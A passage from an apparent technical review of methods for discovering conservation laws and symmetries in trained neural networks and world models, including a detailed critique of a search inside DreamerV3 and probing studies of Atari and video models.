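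A planetary orbit has three conserved quantities, which appeared in coordinates 1, 2 and 6 of the map. Coordinates 3 to 5 only repeated information from coordinates 1 and 2. A scoring rule removed the repeats, using a cutoff that Lu and colleagues chose because it worked across all their experiments. Quantities that move the clouds further apart come earlier in the map. Their order therefore depends on the choice of units, since there is no uniquely correct way to compare a metre with a metre per second.

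The larger problem for a search inside a world model is that the method assumes conservation without testing it. If damped pendulums were released from different heights, the higher releases would produce larger clouds of points, so the map would order the pendulums by starting energy even though they are all losing energy. Lu and colleagues avoid this with their chemical pattern, which is also a dissipative system, by discarding the first part of every run.

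### Starting from the equations

A researcher who has the equations of motion can test a candidate conserved quantity C without trajectories. If the state s changes at the rate f(s), then C changes at the rate ∇C(s) · f(s), where ∇C is the gradient of C. The candidate is conserved if this rate is zero at every state. For the spring, x² changes at the rate 2xv and v² at the rate −2xv, so their sum is constant.

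*Discovering New Interpretable Conservation Laws as Sparse Invariants* (Liu, Sturm and colleagues, 2023) presents the Sparse Invariant Detector, a program that automates this calculation. The user supplies the equations and a list of candidate functions. The program computes how fast each function changes at many random states and finds every weighted sum of the functions whose rate of change is zero at all those states. It then looks for versions of these sums with few nonzero weights and discards any that are functions of the others.

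For three interacting species with populations x, y and z, the list contained the 19 products of up to three populations. The program found four solutions, of which only two, x + y + z and xyz, were independent. When the list was limited to products of at most two populations, the program found only x + y + z. It therefore finds every law that can be written using the terms on the list, and no others.

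The detector has also found laws that experts had missed. Specialists had worked out 12 conserved quantities for a small tetrahedron of ideal fluid, and the detector found 14. The two new ones can be interpreted as angular momentum relative to the centre of mass. In a model of ozone formation that tracks 11 chemicals, experts knew that the amounts of carbon and nitrogen stay constant. The detector found a third quantity, a weighted sum of all 11 concentrations, which varied by less than 0.1 percent in 995 of 1,000 simulations. Liu, Sturm and their colleagues couldn't explain it and didn't know whether it was exactly conserved. A successful search of an unfamiliar world model could easily produce a quantity that researchers can't explain or confirm is exactly conserved.

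Liu, Madhavan and Tegmark (2022), in *AI Poincaré 2.0*, replaced the list of functions with neural networks. The program trains as many networks together as the state has numbers. One part of the loss penalises any change in a network's output along the motion, and another penalises pairs of networks whose gradients point in similar directions. Counting the independent gradients after training gives the number of conservation laws. A separate search for short formulas found 16 of the 20 laws in the test systems.

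Since this version doesn't rely on trajectories, it doesn't need ergodicity and can handle friction to a limited extent. The network fitted a damped spring's spiralling invariant poorly at moderate damping, because networks tend to learn smooth functions. At very light damping the loss was almost zero, but the network had learned a function of the distance from rest, which is essentially the energy. A researcher who saw only the low loss could easily miss the friction.

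Another way to find several laws is to learn them one at a time. In *Machine learning independent conservation laws through neural deflation* (2023), the loss for each new network includes a division by a measure of how independent it is from the earlier ones. A copy of an earlier law makes the divisor tiny and the loss large. When no independent law remains, the loss on fresh data jumps, which gives the number of laws. The method is for Hamiltonian systems and counts only laws "in involution", roughly meaning that each stays constant under the motion that any of the others would generate if it were the Hamiltonian. For a planet orbiting in a plane, at most two of the three conserved quantities can satisfy this, so the count should be lower than AI Poincaré's. *Data-Driven Discovery of Conservation Laws from Trajectories via Neural Deflation* (2024) extends the method to recordings by first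 fitting a Hamiltonian to them.

Adriazola, Kevrekidis and colleagues (2026), in *From Flow-Box Invariants to Global Conservation Laws*, use deflation to separate global laws from the local invariants that exist near almost any state. They drop the involution requirement and search a small region, then progressively larger ones around it. For a system with n variables, the number of invariants found starts at n − 1 and falls towards the number of global laws as the region grows. It falls later in systems that are closer to having a full set of global laws. According to Adriazola and colleagues, every earlier method searched a fixed region or dataset, so none could tell a local invariant from a global law. Their method can sometimes show where an invariant breaks down, such as at a resting point, but in more complicated systems the breakdown is gradual and spread out.

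### From a fitted network to a formula

Real recordings are noisy and often come without equations. Doshi (2025), in *Automated Discovery of Conservation Laws via Hybrid Neural ODE-Transformers*, first trains a network to predict how fast the state changes, then searches that network for invariants. A second network, a transformer, proposes formulas and learns by reinforcement to propose ones that the first network keeps constant. Finally, a verifier checks each formula at 10,000 states. On recordings with 2 percent noise, the pipeline found the pendulum's energy in 90 percent of runs, against 60 percent for PySR, a symbolic regression program that worked directly on the recordings. For a planet's energy, the figures were 70 and 15 percent. (The threshold that Doshi gives as an example for the verifier, 10⁻⁶, is puzzlingly strict. A network fitted to noisy data would normally get the rates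 of change wrong by much more than that, so even the true energy ought to fail.)

The most interesting result is one that Doshi lists as a failure. When the first network had learned the pendulum badly, the pipeline accepted the formula

0.8(p² + q²) + 0.3 sin q

where q is the angle and p the momentum. The network kept this quantity constant, but it deviated by 15 percent on real trajectories. A physicist would be right to reject it. For someone who wants to know what the network has learned, however, it is a correct answer, because it identifies a quantity that the network preserves and the pendulum doesn't.

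In *From Data to Laws*, Ray (2026) claims that a pipeline called NGCG discovers conserved quantities "without false positives". It trains ten small networks to minimise the ratio of the variance within trajectories to the variance between them, and keeps the best. It then looks for formulas with PySR and with an eigenvector calculation similar to the one above. A formula has to pass two tests on new trajectories. Its fluctuation within a trajectory must be under 1 percent of its average value, and its averages on different trajectories must differ by at least ten times that fluctuation. The second test is essential because a quantity that isn't conserved can easily pass the first. For example, adding 1,000 to a spring's position makes its fluctuations tiny compared with its average. On the Lorenz system, a chaotic model of convection, several formulas passed the first test and failed the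 second.

NGCG reported laws for all four systems that Ray lists as having them and for none of the five listed as having none. But two of those five do have a conserved quantity, so Ray scored NGCG's failures to find them as correct rejections. One is a frictionless double pendulum, which conserves energy. AI Poincaré counted that law, and Lu and colleagues recovered the energy with a rank correlation of 0.996. The other is the restricted three-body problem, in which a light object moves near the Earth and the Moon. This system conserves the Jacobi integral, an energy-like quantity in the frame that rotates with the two large bodies.

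The successes are also hard to interpret. In three of the four systems, Ray varied physical parameters between trajectories, such as the stiffness of a spring, but gave the network only the state. Loops for springs of different stiffness cross in the plane of position and momentum, and a function that is constant along two crossing loops must have the same value on both. With a continuous range of stiffnesses, crossings link practically all the loops, so no continuous function of position and momentum alone can be constant along each loop and still differ between them. Ray notes that a formula with fixed coefficients can't generally be conserved across such data, yet the pipeline accepted a trigonometric formula for the spring. It's unclear how that formula passed both tests.

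The fourth system, the Hénon–Heiles model of a star's motion in a galaxy, has no varying parameters. The eigenvector calculation convincingly recovered its exact Hamiltonian. But Ray had chosen the functions to suit the known answer, both here, where the list consisted of polynomials, and in the predator–prey system, where it included logarithms.

### Applying the algorithms to latent states

Suppose a world model uses 512 numbers to represent a frictionless pendulum. Only the angle and velocity matter, so ideally the latent states all lie on a two-dimensional surface, and each swing is a loop on that surface. AI Poincaré's subtraction would give 512 − 1 = 511 conserved quantities. One is the energy. The other 510 are uninformative, because they are constraints that the encoder imposes on every latent state. Subtracting the dimension of a single trajectory, which is 1, from the dimension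 of all the trajectories pooled together, which is 2, could correct for this.

ConservNet could fail undetected, because its loss requires the output to differ between real states and noisy ones but not between trajectories. A function that measures distance from the encoder's surface is zero on all the real data and varies when noise pushes states off the surface, so with the right scale it achieves a perfect loss. Dividing by the variance between trajectories, as NGCG does, rules this function out.

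The invariance ratio also rules out such constraints if the researcher first removes directions in which the latent states don't vary. But it is hard to use with many latent coordinates, because the number of features grows so quickly. Bao's 1,819 features are all the products of up to four of 12 latent coordinates, and 512 coordinates would give 2.9 billion. The search therefore must first reduce the latent state to a few directions, usually those with the most variance, and it will miss the energy if the energy has only a small effect on those directions.

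Optimal transport works better in high dimensions because it only needs distances between states. But the encoder determines those distances. If the colour of the wall behind the pendulum changes the latent state more than the energy does, the first coordinates of the map will encode colour.

Methods that start from equations need several changes before they suit a learned world model, even though anyone with access to the model can run its transition from any latent state. The Sparse Invariant Detector can draw its test states at random, but here they should come from real observations, because almost all random latent vectors would lie off the encoder's surface, where the transition has not been trained. The detector also counts a law only if a measure of its violation is below 10⁻⁸, which an ordinary trained network is unlikely to achieve. AI Poincaré 2.0 would have to train 512 networks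 at once, and it would count the encoder's constraints as laws.

These methods also assume continuous motion, whereas a transition moves the state in finite steps. At 20 frames per second, a 1 m pendulum making small swings completes about a fortieth of a cycle between frames. Taking the dot product of the energy gradient with the change in state gives an apparent energy loss of 2.5 percent per frame, even for a transition that conserves energy exactly, because the calculation follows a straight line while states of equal energy lie on a curve. Comparing C(T(z)) with C(z) directly avoids this error.

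Of these algorithms, formula searches lose the most effectiveness when applied to latent states instead of physical variables. The pendulum's energy has a short formula in terms of angle and velocity, but the encoder is an unknown and probably complicated function of both, so there's no reason to expect a short formula in terms of the latent numbers. A search of latent states will more often return a long weighted sum or another neural network. The practical way to identify what the result measures is to compare its values with separately recorded physical quantities.

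## Searches inside trained networks

A few researchers have searched trained networks for symmetries or conserved quantities that the networks had learned. The networks range from small autoencoders to DreamerV3's world model, and some searches need far more prior knowledge than others.

### Symmetries of a trained autoencoder

Mototake (2020), in *Interpretable Conservation Law Estimation by Deriving the Symmetries of Dynamics*, proposed using Noether's theorem to extract conservation laws from trained networks. The method finds the symmetries of what a network has learned and converts each one into a conserved quantity.

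The network is an autoencoder, which compresses its input into a narrow hidden layer and then reconstructs it. Each input contains a system's positions and momenta at one moment and again a short time later. The narrow layer has room only for the patterns in the training data, so the autoencoder reconstructs a pair of states well if the system could produce it, and badly otherwise. Mototake transforms all the data with a matrix A, for example by rotating it, and measures the average of

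‖Ax − f(Ax)‖²

where x is an original input and f(Ax) is the autoencoder's reconstruction of the transformed one. If this error stays small, the transformed data still look like possible motion, and A counts as a symmetry.

A random sampler collects many matrices with small errors. In Mototake's tests they form a curve in the space of matrices, and the curve passes through the matrix that changes nothing. Its direction at that point gives a tiny transformation, which shifts the position by δq and the momentum by δp. Noether's theorem then gives a conserved quantity G through

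δq = ∂G/∂p and δp = −∂G/∂q

These are Hamilton's equations with G in place of the Hamiltonian and the symmetry in place of the passage of time.

The simplest test was an object moving in a straight line at constant velocity. Mototake allowed transformations that multiply the position and momentum by a and then add b to the position. The sampler converged to a = 1 but did not constrain b, so any shift in position is a symmetry. For a small shift ε, δq = ε and δp = 0, and solving the two equations gives G = εp, so the conserved quantity is momentum.

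For a planet orbiting a star, the matrices with small errors were rotations to within about 2 percent, and this rotational symmetry implies that angular momentum is conserved. When Mototake tried the sampler on points spread over half a sphere, it found reflections as well as rotations. For the planet it found only rotations, which is correct because the mirror image of an orbit runs in the opposite direction.

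However, all the planet's data came from one circular orbit. Rotating a planet along a circular orbit has the same effect as waiting, so on this data the symmetry is also a shift in time, which corresponds to conservation of energy. Mototake's search returned angular momentum because it considered only linear transformations, and the linear transformation that fits this orbit is also a rotation away from the orbit.

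The most ambitious test used the Reynolds model, a simulation of flocking in which each animal moves towards its neighbours, avoids crowding them and matches their direction. With suitable settings, 200 simulated fish swim in a ring. Mototake described each fish by its position and momentum relative to the group's average and treated the fish as interchangeable. The matrices again resembled rotations, though less exactly, and the result was angular momentum, as before. This agrees with an earlier study of such rings. Noether's theorem doesn't strictly cover this system, because the forces between the fish don't come from a Hamiltonian. A steady ring also looks the same after any rotation because it is round, so it is hard to determine from this test whether the result reflects a conservation law or only the ring's shape.

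It would be hard to do the same with a world model. Mototake supplied the coordinates, the kind of transformation and the width of the hidden layer, and looked for a single conservation law in each test. With several laws, the number of curve fits would grow exponentially. More fundamentally, the equations for G need each position paired with its momentum, and nobody knows which latent numbers, if any, act as positions and momenta.

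Later methods extract symmetries from trained networks with less guesswork. *LieGG* (2022) does so without a list of candidate transformations, and *A Unified Framework to Enforce, Discover, and Promote Symmetry in Machine Learning* (2023) shows that an eigenvalue calculation can recover a trained model's continuous symmetries. *Detecting Symmetries with Neural Networks* (2020) describes a visual search for clusters in an inner layer of a classifier, where points related by a symmetry ended up close together. Networks that had learned to output a number didn't expose symmetries in the same way. All three methods find symmetries, but getting a conserved quantity from a symmetry requires the network's transition to have a Hamiltonian form, which ordinary transitions lack.

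### Two networks that are easy to read

In *Discovering Symmetry Invariants and Conserved Quantities by Interpreting Siamese Neural Networks*, Wetzel, Melko and colleagues (2020) trained a network on a task that practically requires an invariant, instead of using symmetries. The network receives two observations of position and velocity and must decide whether they come from the same orbit. Two identical copies of a network f each reduce one observation to a single number, and the decision depends only on (f(x) − f(x′))². The natural solution is an f that is constant along each orbit and differs between orbits. The training data contained no energies or angular momenta, but did label which observations came from the same orbit.

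After training, the network was right on 97 percent of new pairs. Wetzel and colleagues then fitted polynomials in the position (x, y) and velocity (v_x, v_y) to the output of f. A quadratic fit was almost perfect, and two terms dwarfed the rest:

−403.7 x·v_y + 402.4 y·v_x

This is the angular momentum times about −403. The output had no visible correlation with energy, since one invariant was enough for the task. To find the energy, they generated new orbits that all had the same angular momentum and trained the network again. The network did even better, and its output correlated strongly with energy, but the polynomial fit failed because energy includes a term in 1/r, where r is the distance from the star, which low-degree polynomials approximate badly. They recovered the formula after adding 1/r to the list of features. A researcher who didn't already know the law of gravity might not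 have thought of adding it.

They also tested what happens when no invariant is left. In an experiment on special relativity, the network had to recognise one event as seen by two moving observers. It learned to compute the spacetime interval, the only combination of time and distance that is the same for all observers. When they gave every event the same interval, accuracy fell to 57 percent, barely better than guessing. They point out that a network too weak to learn a second invariant would fail in the same way. According to the review *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (2025), later versions of this approach added loss functions for learning several independent quantities.

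A world model can work without computing an invariant, but some world models have a transition simple enough to inspect for invariants directly. If the transition is a matrix M and a list of weights w satisfies wᵀM = wᵀ, then w · Mz = w · z for every latent state z, so the weighted sum w · z is invariant. The number of linearly independent solutions w is the number of independent linear invariants, and each of these solutions is a left eigenvector of M with eigenvalue 1.

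Ruiz-Morales and colleagues trained a JEPA on 18 kinds of time series and examined the eigenvalues of its predictor, a 32-by-32 matrix. For the version initialized as the identity matrix, which copies its input unchanged, they report 18 dominant eigenvalues near 1, one for each kind of series. But all 32 eigenvalues equaled 1 before training, and the trained matrix stayed so close to the identity that all 32 must still lie within 0.14 of 1. The eigenvalues therefore can't single out the 18 kinds.

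The version that started at random would be a better test. If it learned the 18 kinds as invariants, 18 of its eigenvalues should have moved to 1 during training. Ruiz-Morales and colleagues explain its dense matrix as the same solution in different coordinates, but copying has the same matrix in every coordinate system. The matrix could still copy the part of the latent space that the data occupy and do something arbitrary elsewhere, and its eigenvalues would show whether it does.

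### A search of DreamerV3

The most direct search of an ordinary world model so far is Bao's, from August 2026. Bao trained only the predictive parts of DreamerV3, without the parts that choose actions, on 204 short videos of a simulated pendulum. The network had 13.5 million parameters and trained for at most 30 minutes. The pendulum had no motor and started at low speed anywhere within 103° of upright, so it went over the top in about one in six videos. Bao repeated the training from three random starting points, froze the networks, and ran each on 52 more videos.

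The search takes the 12 directions in which DreamerV3's running memory varies most and covers every polynomial of degree 4 or less in the memory's coordinates along them. The eigenvalue calculation for the invariance ratio ranks the polynomials, and a second criterion, flow alignment, picks one from the space that the best eight span. Neither step uses the pendulum's angle, velocity or energy.

Flow alignment serves to choose between candidates that the invariance ratio can't separate, such as the energy E and its square. From each latent state, Bao applies the transition once without a new frame and records the displacement F. The search then looks for a candidate C and a matrix B that satisfy

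F ≈ B∇C, with Bᵀ = −B

where ∇C is the gradient of C. A matrix with Bᵀ = −B is called antisymmetric. In two dimensions such a matrix rotates every vector by 90 degrees and rescales it, so the equation describes motion at right angles to the gradient, as Hamilton's equations do. The right angle survives in 12 dimensions. The rate at which C changes along the motion B∇C is ∇CᵀB∇C. This is a single number, so it equals its own transpose:

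∇CᵀB∇C = ∇CᵀBᵀ∇C = −∇CᵀB∇C

Only zero equals its own negative, so C stays constant.

The speed of the motion distinguishes E from E². By the chain rule, the gradient of E² is 2E∇E. If B∇E matches the real flow exactly, replacing E with E² makes the predicted motion twice as fast as it should be on a swing with an energy of 1 and six times as fast on a swing with an energy of 3. Halving B corrects the first swing but leaves the second three times as fast as it should be, and no single B corrects both. The same argument rules out every function of E except a shifted or rescaled copy.

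The argument requires a single matrix B that works for every state, but a latent space generally has no such matrix. The encoder turns angle and velocity into curved coordinates, where the matrix corresponding to B varies from state to state. This is probably why the fits are poor. Bao reports a mismatch between F and B∇C of 0.83 to 0.87 for the trained networks, apparently on a scale where 1 means that B∇C explains none of F.

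### Untrained and damped networks

The recovered polynomial correlated closely with the pendulum's energy, E, in all three networks (0.973, 0.967 and 0.975). These correlations can't confirm that the search returned E rather than E², because E² itself has a linear correlation of roughly 0.95 with E for the starting positions and speeds that Bao used. Bao also ran the search on six untrained networks with random weights and on three networks trained on videos of a damped pendulum.

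| | Trained, frictionless (3 networks) | Untrained (6 networks) | Trained, damped (3 networks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with energy | 0.967 to 0.975 | 0.170 to 0.908 | 0.018 to 0.090 |
| Share of the polynomial's variance that lies within trajectories | about 0.0001 | not given | 0.20 to 0.27 |
| Invariance ratio on held-out trajectories | 0.003 to 0.012 | not given | 0.98 to 0.99 |
| Mismatch between F and B∇C | 0.83 to 0.87 | 0.91 or more | 0.93 to 0.96 |

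The untrained networks show that a high correlation can arise without learning. Four of the six scored above 0.7, the success threshold Bao had kept from earlier experiments. A network with random weights scrambles the frames it receives, but its memory still holds traces of the pendulum's angle and velocity. For a frictionless pendulum, energy is essentially the only quantity that stays constant within a video and differs between videos, so a search for such a quantity will often find energy in any memory that retains angle and velocity.

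All three trained networks scored higher than all six untrained ones. If training made no difference, this would happen by chance about once in 84 tries, so the result is suggestive but weak evidence. Bao gives more weight to consistency, because the trained networks' scores are within 0.01 of each other, while the untrained networks' scores range from almost no correlation to a strong one.

The damped networks test whether the search invents invariants. Bao chose the amount of friction from the simulator alone, before training any damped network, because under heavy friction all the pendulums soon hang still and everything looks constant. The chosen level removes 17 percent of the energy in each swing, according to Bao. (By the usual definition of the damping ratio, Bao's value of 0.03 removes 17 percent of the amplitude and about 31 percent of the energy.)

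The search correctly found nothing convincing in these networks. But it also didn't identify the energy of a lightly damped pendulum as the nearest thing to an invariant, which one might have expected because that energy falls only gradually. Overfitting may be the reason. Bao argues that choosing among the best eight candidates guards against overfitting because it leaves only eight adjustable numbers instead of 1,819. But the eigenvalue calculation produced those eight by adjusting all 1,819 weights, so the restriction protects less than it seems to.

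The held-out ratios are better evidence, although they belong to a slightly different candidate, chosen by the invariance ratio alone. They are close to 0 for the frictionless networks, so the candidate stays nearly constant on new trajectories too. For the damped networks they are close to 1, as expected if the polynomial fitted chance patterns in the data. A damped network could track the falling energy perfectly and still get this result, so a search that finds no conserved quantity doesn't show that the network fails to represent energy.

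These comparisons have a more serious limitation, because Bao measures constancy while the network receives real video, and each new frame corrects its memory. The pendulum's energy is constant in the video, so any network that retains angle and velocity will contain a function that stays constant, even if its transition would not conserve energy without the frames. The results for the damped networks fit this explanation too, because energy is not constant in their videos.

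Only flow alignment uses the transition running alone, and it contributes little. When Bao chose the polynomial by the invariance ratio alone, the correlation with energy fell from 0.973 to 0.950, and the results varied more between networks. So the search is convincing evidence that the memory of a trained DreamerV3 world model contains the energy in a consistent form, but much weaker evidence that the transition preserves it. A direct test would compare C before and after one step without a new frame, in both trained and untrained networks.

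### Correcting a rollout

During a rollout, the recovered quantity drifts. Bao tested whether the drift matters by correcting it. At every step, the correction moves the latent state z back towards the level set on which it started:

z ← z − α (C(z) − C₀) ∇C(z) / ‖∇C(z)‖²

Here C₀ is the value of C at the start of the rollout. The state moves along the gradient because C changes fastest in that direction. Dividing by the squared length of the gradient makes α the fraction of the error that one correction removes, at least for small errors.

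For example, let C = x² + v² for a mass on a spring, and suppose a rollout started with C₀ = 4 and has drifted to x = 1.9 and v = 0, where C is 3.61. The gradient is (3.8, 0), with a squared length of 14.44. With α = 0.4, the correction adds 0.4 × 0.39 × 3.8 / 14.44 = 0.041 to x. This raises C to 3.77, which closes about 40 percent of the gap.

The correction returns the mass to the right loop but doesn't correct its position along it. If a pendulum in a rollout has fallen half a swing behind the real one, restoring its energy won't bring it back into step. Correcting the energy early can still help, because a pendulum with the wrong energy also swings at the wrong rate.

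Bao tried four correction strengths up to α = 0.4 and compared 50-step rollouts with the real video, pixel by pixel. At the strongest setting, the error fell by 2.9, 3.3 and 3.5 percent in the three frictionless networks. In the damped networks, correcting the polynomial that the search had returned changed the error by only 0.5 percent. Bao also applied the same procedure to 20 random polynomials in each frictionless network, which raised the error by a median of 54 percent.

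The gain is small but consistent, and on two networks none of the random polynomials reduced the error at the strongest setting. On the remaining network, 7 of the 20 did. Three of the 20 also beat the recovered quantity on Bao's main measure, the slope of the error as α increases. The best of them cut the error by 21.9 percent, compared with 2.9 percent for the recovered quantity. Bao doesn't know why this network differs. Its rollouts evidently contain some larger error that has little to do with energy, and one random constraint happened to reduce it.

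Bao fitted C to the same 52 videos used to score the correction, and acknowledges the overlap. Bao argues that the comparison with the random polynomials is still fair because they were scored on the same videos. But Bao did not fit the random polynomials to those videos, so only the recovered quantity could benefit from the overlap. This would be easy to fix, since the simulator can produce as many new videos as needed.

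Random polynomials are also a weak baseline. A random polynomial normally changes as a real pendulum swings, so holding it at its starting value predictably moves the latent state away from the true one. A harder comparison would use a constraint that real latent states also satisfy but that is unrelated to energy, such as staying close to the region where those states lie.

The recovered polynomial may partly act as such a constraint. Real latent states should occupy a two-dimensional surface within the 12 directions. The data determine C on that surface but provide little information about its gradient in the other ten directions, and the correction follows the whole gradient. Some of the improvement could therefore come from pulling the state back towards the surface. Alternatively, an arbitrary part of the gradient could push the state off the surface and hide a larger benefit.

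Bao also found that rollouts in which C had drifted more in total tended to have larger errors. The accumulated drift accounted for 19 percent of the variation in error between rollouts at the horizon where it predicted best. A formula based on elapsed time accounted for 2 percent. This is a correlation, and a rollout that is going wrong for any reason would probably get C wrong too. Correcting C is the stronger test because it changes C and leaves the rest of the procedure unchanged. It also differs from Liao and Cao's single-step replacement, which excludes compounding errors and so could miss a quantity that has no effect on one step but matters over fifty.

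### Choosing how much of the memory to search

The result depends heavily on how many latent directions the search keeps. With 6 directions, the correlation with energy was 0.721, well within the range of the untrained networks. It rose to 0.967 with 8 directions and stayed there with 12. In two of the three networks, directions 7 to 12 carried about twice as much information about energy as the first six, although the memory varies less along them. A search that kept only the few most variable directions would therefore have missed much of the information about energy.

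Bao also pushed the latent state along each direction and measured the damage to the rollout. Over 40 steps, the directions in which the memory varied most tended to do less damage, so variance is a poor guide to what the prediction depends on. (Over 100 steps the pattern disappeared.)

Bao fixed the number of directions on three development networks before examining the final three, which prevents one kind of cherry-picking. But someone without access to the true energy would still need a way to choose that number. The mismatch from flow alignment would have been misleading, because the worst search, with 6 directions, had the best mismatch, at 0.738, compared with 0.876 for 12 directions. The held-out invariance ratio, which also needs no labels, might be a more reliable guide.

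The pendulum is also about the easiest system for a search like this. It has one moving part and one conserved quantity, so almost any successful search will return some function of energy. Bao lists actions, systems with several objects, and contact between objects as untested.

### Later work on trained models

As of early December 2026, no one seems to have published a replication of Bao's experiment. Several papers from October and November are relevant to parts of it.

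*LeHami* (2026) reports a similar drift in a different kind of world model. In rollouts of a frictionless pendulum by LeWM, an ordinary JEPA, the latent states drifted across energy levels instead of staying on one. The energy here was learned by another network, and the paper cautions that such latent quantities can't show on their own whether a physical quantity is conserved. Still, the result suggests that the drift isn't specific to DreamerV3.

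Francisco, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Recovered or Memorized?*, trained 35 versions of TD-MPC2, a world model without a decoder, on a pendulum with friction and a motor. That pendulum has no conserved energy, and they didn't search for one. They compared the models' rollouts with the simulator on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is the score for predicting no movement. The score compares the shapes of two paths and doesn't penalize differences in timing.

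Over 10 steps, the models' average scores under seven training settings ranged from 0.38 to 0.64. A simple program that found the most similar state in the training data and repeated what followed it scored 0.11 to 0.33. By 25 steps, the models' averages had fallen to between −0.56 and 0.11, so on the whole they did no better than predicting no movement. When Francisco and colleagues pushed the latent state to a new value, the response the models predicted after 10 steps was further from the simulator's response than a prediction of no response would have been. They note that their linear map from latent states to observations could have missed dynamics that the models encode in a more complicated way. If DreamerV3's rollouts also contain many kinds of error, a 3 percent gain from correcting one quantity is about what one would expect.

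Saltzis and Tefas (2026), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Networks*, trained a predictor whose latent numbers should all be conserved. The encoder receives a state and its time, and the decoder turns the latent numbers back into the state at any other time. They prove that the prediction error on the training data is zero exactly when the latent numbers stay constant along each stretch of trajectory. The pendulum's angle and velocity at time zero would meet this condition, since they never change for a given swing. Energy is a function of those two numbers, but the training does nothing to isolate it.

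Saltzis and Tefas found the energy by fitting polynomials in the network's latent variables to known energy values. The fits had an R² of at least 0.944 on a spring, a pendulum and the Hénon–Heiles system. Because this last step used the known energies, it is a probe rather than a search without labels. The network also received true positions and momenta instead of video, and its design guarantees Hamiltonian motion.

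The most worrying result for searches of real video is that irrelevant constants can obscure the quantities that matter. *Slow-Feature Goal Scoring for Planning and Steering Manipulation Policies with World Models* (2026) describes robot simulations with visual noise that stays fixed within each episode and changes between episodes, much like the coloured walls in the pendulum example. In one world model, most of the slowly changing latent directions encoded the noise, and the positions of the robot's hand and the block were readable only when many more directions were included. In LeWM, the latent space collapsed and neither position was readable. A search for whatever stays constant within a trajectory would probably return the noise first. Bao trained and tested on clean simulator images, which could not show whether the search can distinguish the pendulum's energy from a constant in the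 background.

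## Probes: which physical quantities can be read from a model's internal state

Researchers have probed trained networks far more often than they have searched them for invariants, so much of the evidence about what a search could find comes from probes. Most of the probing studies tested for position, speed or force. Few were designed to test for conserved quantities, although some of the quantities they read happen to be constant.

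### Fitting and scoring a probe

To fit a probe, a researcher runs a trained network on many examples, records its internal state h each time, and pairs each h with the true value s of some quantity. The network's weights stay fixed. A linear probe predicts

ŝ = w · h + b

and the fit chooses the weights w and the offset b that give the smallest average squared error, usually with a penalty on large weights. The score comes from examples left out of the fit:

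R² = 1 − Σ(s − ŝ)² / Σ(s − s̄)²

where s̄ is the average true value. A probe that always guesses the average scores 0, and an overfitted probe can do worse than that, which makes R² negative. For yes-or-no questions the usual score is the share of correct answers, and guessing gets 50 percent.

A nonlinear probe replaces the weighted sum with a small neural network, which matters a lot for reading energy. For small swings, in suitable units, a pendulum's energy is θ² + ω². Suppose the latent state consists of exactly θ and ω, and the data contain equally many swings in each direction. Reversing the signs of θ and ω leaves the energy unchanged but reverses the sign of any weighted sum of them, so the best linear probe gives both zero weight and scores 0. A nonlinear probe can learn to square and add them, and it will score close to 1.

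John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks in 2019 to detect probes that learn a task themselves rather than read the answer from the network's internal state. In their version, for language models, each word gets a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears, so a probe can learn the labels only by memorising them. If a probe does nearly as well on the random labels as on the real ones, its accuracy is weak evidence about what the network represents.

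In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) trained several networks to predict a simulated supernova explosion, and all of them did it badly. Estimates from linear probes of the fixed networks had a correlation of at most about 0.2 with the gas's true internal energy. Retraining a whole network to output the energy raised the correlation to 0.71. Since so little about the energy could be read from the original network, the higher score reflects what the network learned during retraining.

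Even a simple probe can read a quantity that the network hasn't learned. A wide layer of random weights computes many nonlinear functions of θ and ω, and a weighted sum of enough of them can approximate θ² + ω². This is one reason energy could sometimes be read from Bao's untrained DreamerV3 networks. To be convincing, a probe must therefore perform better on the trained network than on either an untrained copy or the raw input.

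The raw-input comparison has to use an equivalent probe. In a simulation of turbulent gas by the same group, the internal energy is 1.5 times the pressure, added up over the whole gas, and pressure is one of the network's inputs. A probe of the raw inputs ought to do very well. Its reported correlation was 0.32, compared with 0.83 for the best network's internal state. The probe of the internal state used the same weights at every location and then summed, while the raw-input probe had separate weights for every location and probably overfitted. (This energy isn't conserved either, since the gas cools, although Internò and colleagues describe their method as a way to extract conserved quantities.)

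### Ball and paddle positions in IRIS and DIAMOND

Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, probed two world models trained on the Atari games Breakout and Pong. IRIS turns each frame into 16 discrete codes and predicts the next codes with a transformer. DIAMOND produces the next frame by gradually removing noise from an image. The true positions and scores came from the game's memory, and each probe used 10,000 frames. The best R² values for Breakout were:

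| | Ball, horizontal | Ball, vertical | Paddle | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRIS, linear probe | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| IRIS, nonlinear probe | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| DIAMOND, linear probe | 0.81 | 0.57 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| DIAMOND, nonlinear probe | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Raw pixels | −1.31 | −0.48 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Untrained network | −1.21 | −1.22 | −1.14 | −1.18 |
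| Shuffled labels | −0.51 | −0.49 | −0.53 | −0.52 |

The near-perfect results for the paddle and the game score are the least informative, because the raw pixels do just as well. The ball result looks more interesting, but the baselines are strange. A probe trained on shuffled labels has nothing to learn and should score about 0, so −0.5 suggests heavy overfitting. The untrained network scores −1.14 on the paddle, even though the paddle's position can be read from the pixels it receives. The pixel baseline of −1.31 for the ball may therefore reflect problems with the probe more than a lack of information in the pixels.

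In IRIS, probing the part that encodes single frames gives a score of 0.83 for the ball's horizontal position, and probing the transformer that predicts the future adds only 0.02. In one of DIAMOND's later layers, the linear probe scored −0.27 for the ball's position and the nonlinear probe scored 0.91. It's worth fitting both kinds of probe because a layer can, as here, encode a position that a weighted sum of its activations doesn't recover.

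None of the quantities in the table is conserved. The natural candidate in these games would be the ball's velocity between bounces, but Zhang didn't probe it. Zhang notes that probes of single frames could miss information that the transformer builds up over time.

### Speed and direction in video models

*Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (Joseph, Garrido and colleagues, 2026) probed every layer of two families of large video networks. V-JEPA 2 was trained to predict the encodings of hidden parts of a video, and VideoMAE-v2 to reconstruct the hidden pixels. One test used pairs of clips that were identical except that something impossible happened in one, such as an object vanishing or changing shape. In the early layers of V-JEPA 2, a linear probe could hardly distinguish the two. Its accuracy jumped to between 85 and 95 percent about a third of the way through the network, at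 the same relative depth in all three network sizes. Accuracy peaked in the middle layers and fell towards the output.

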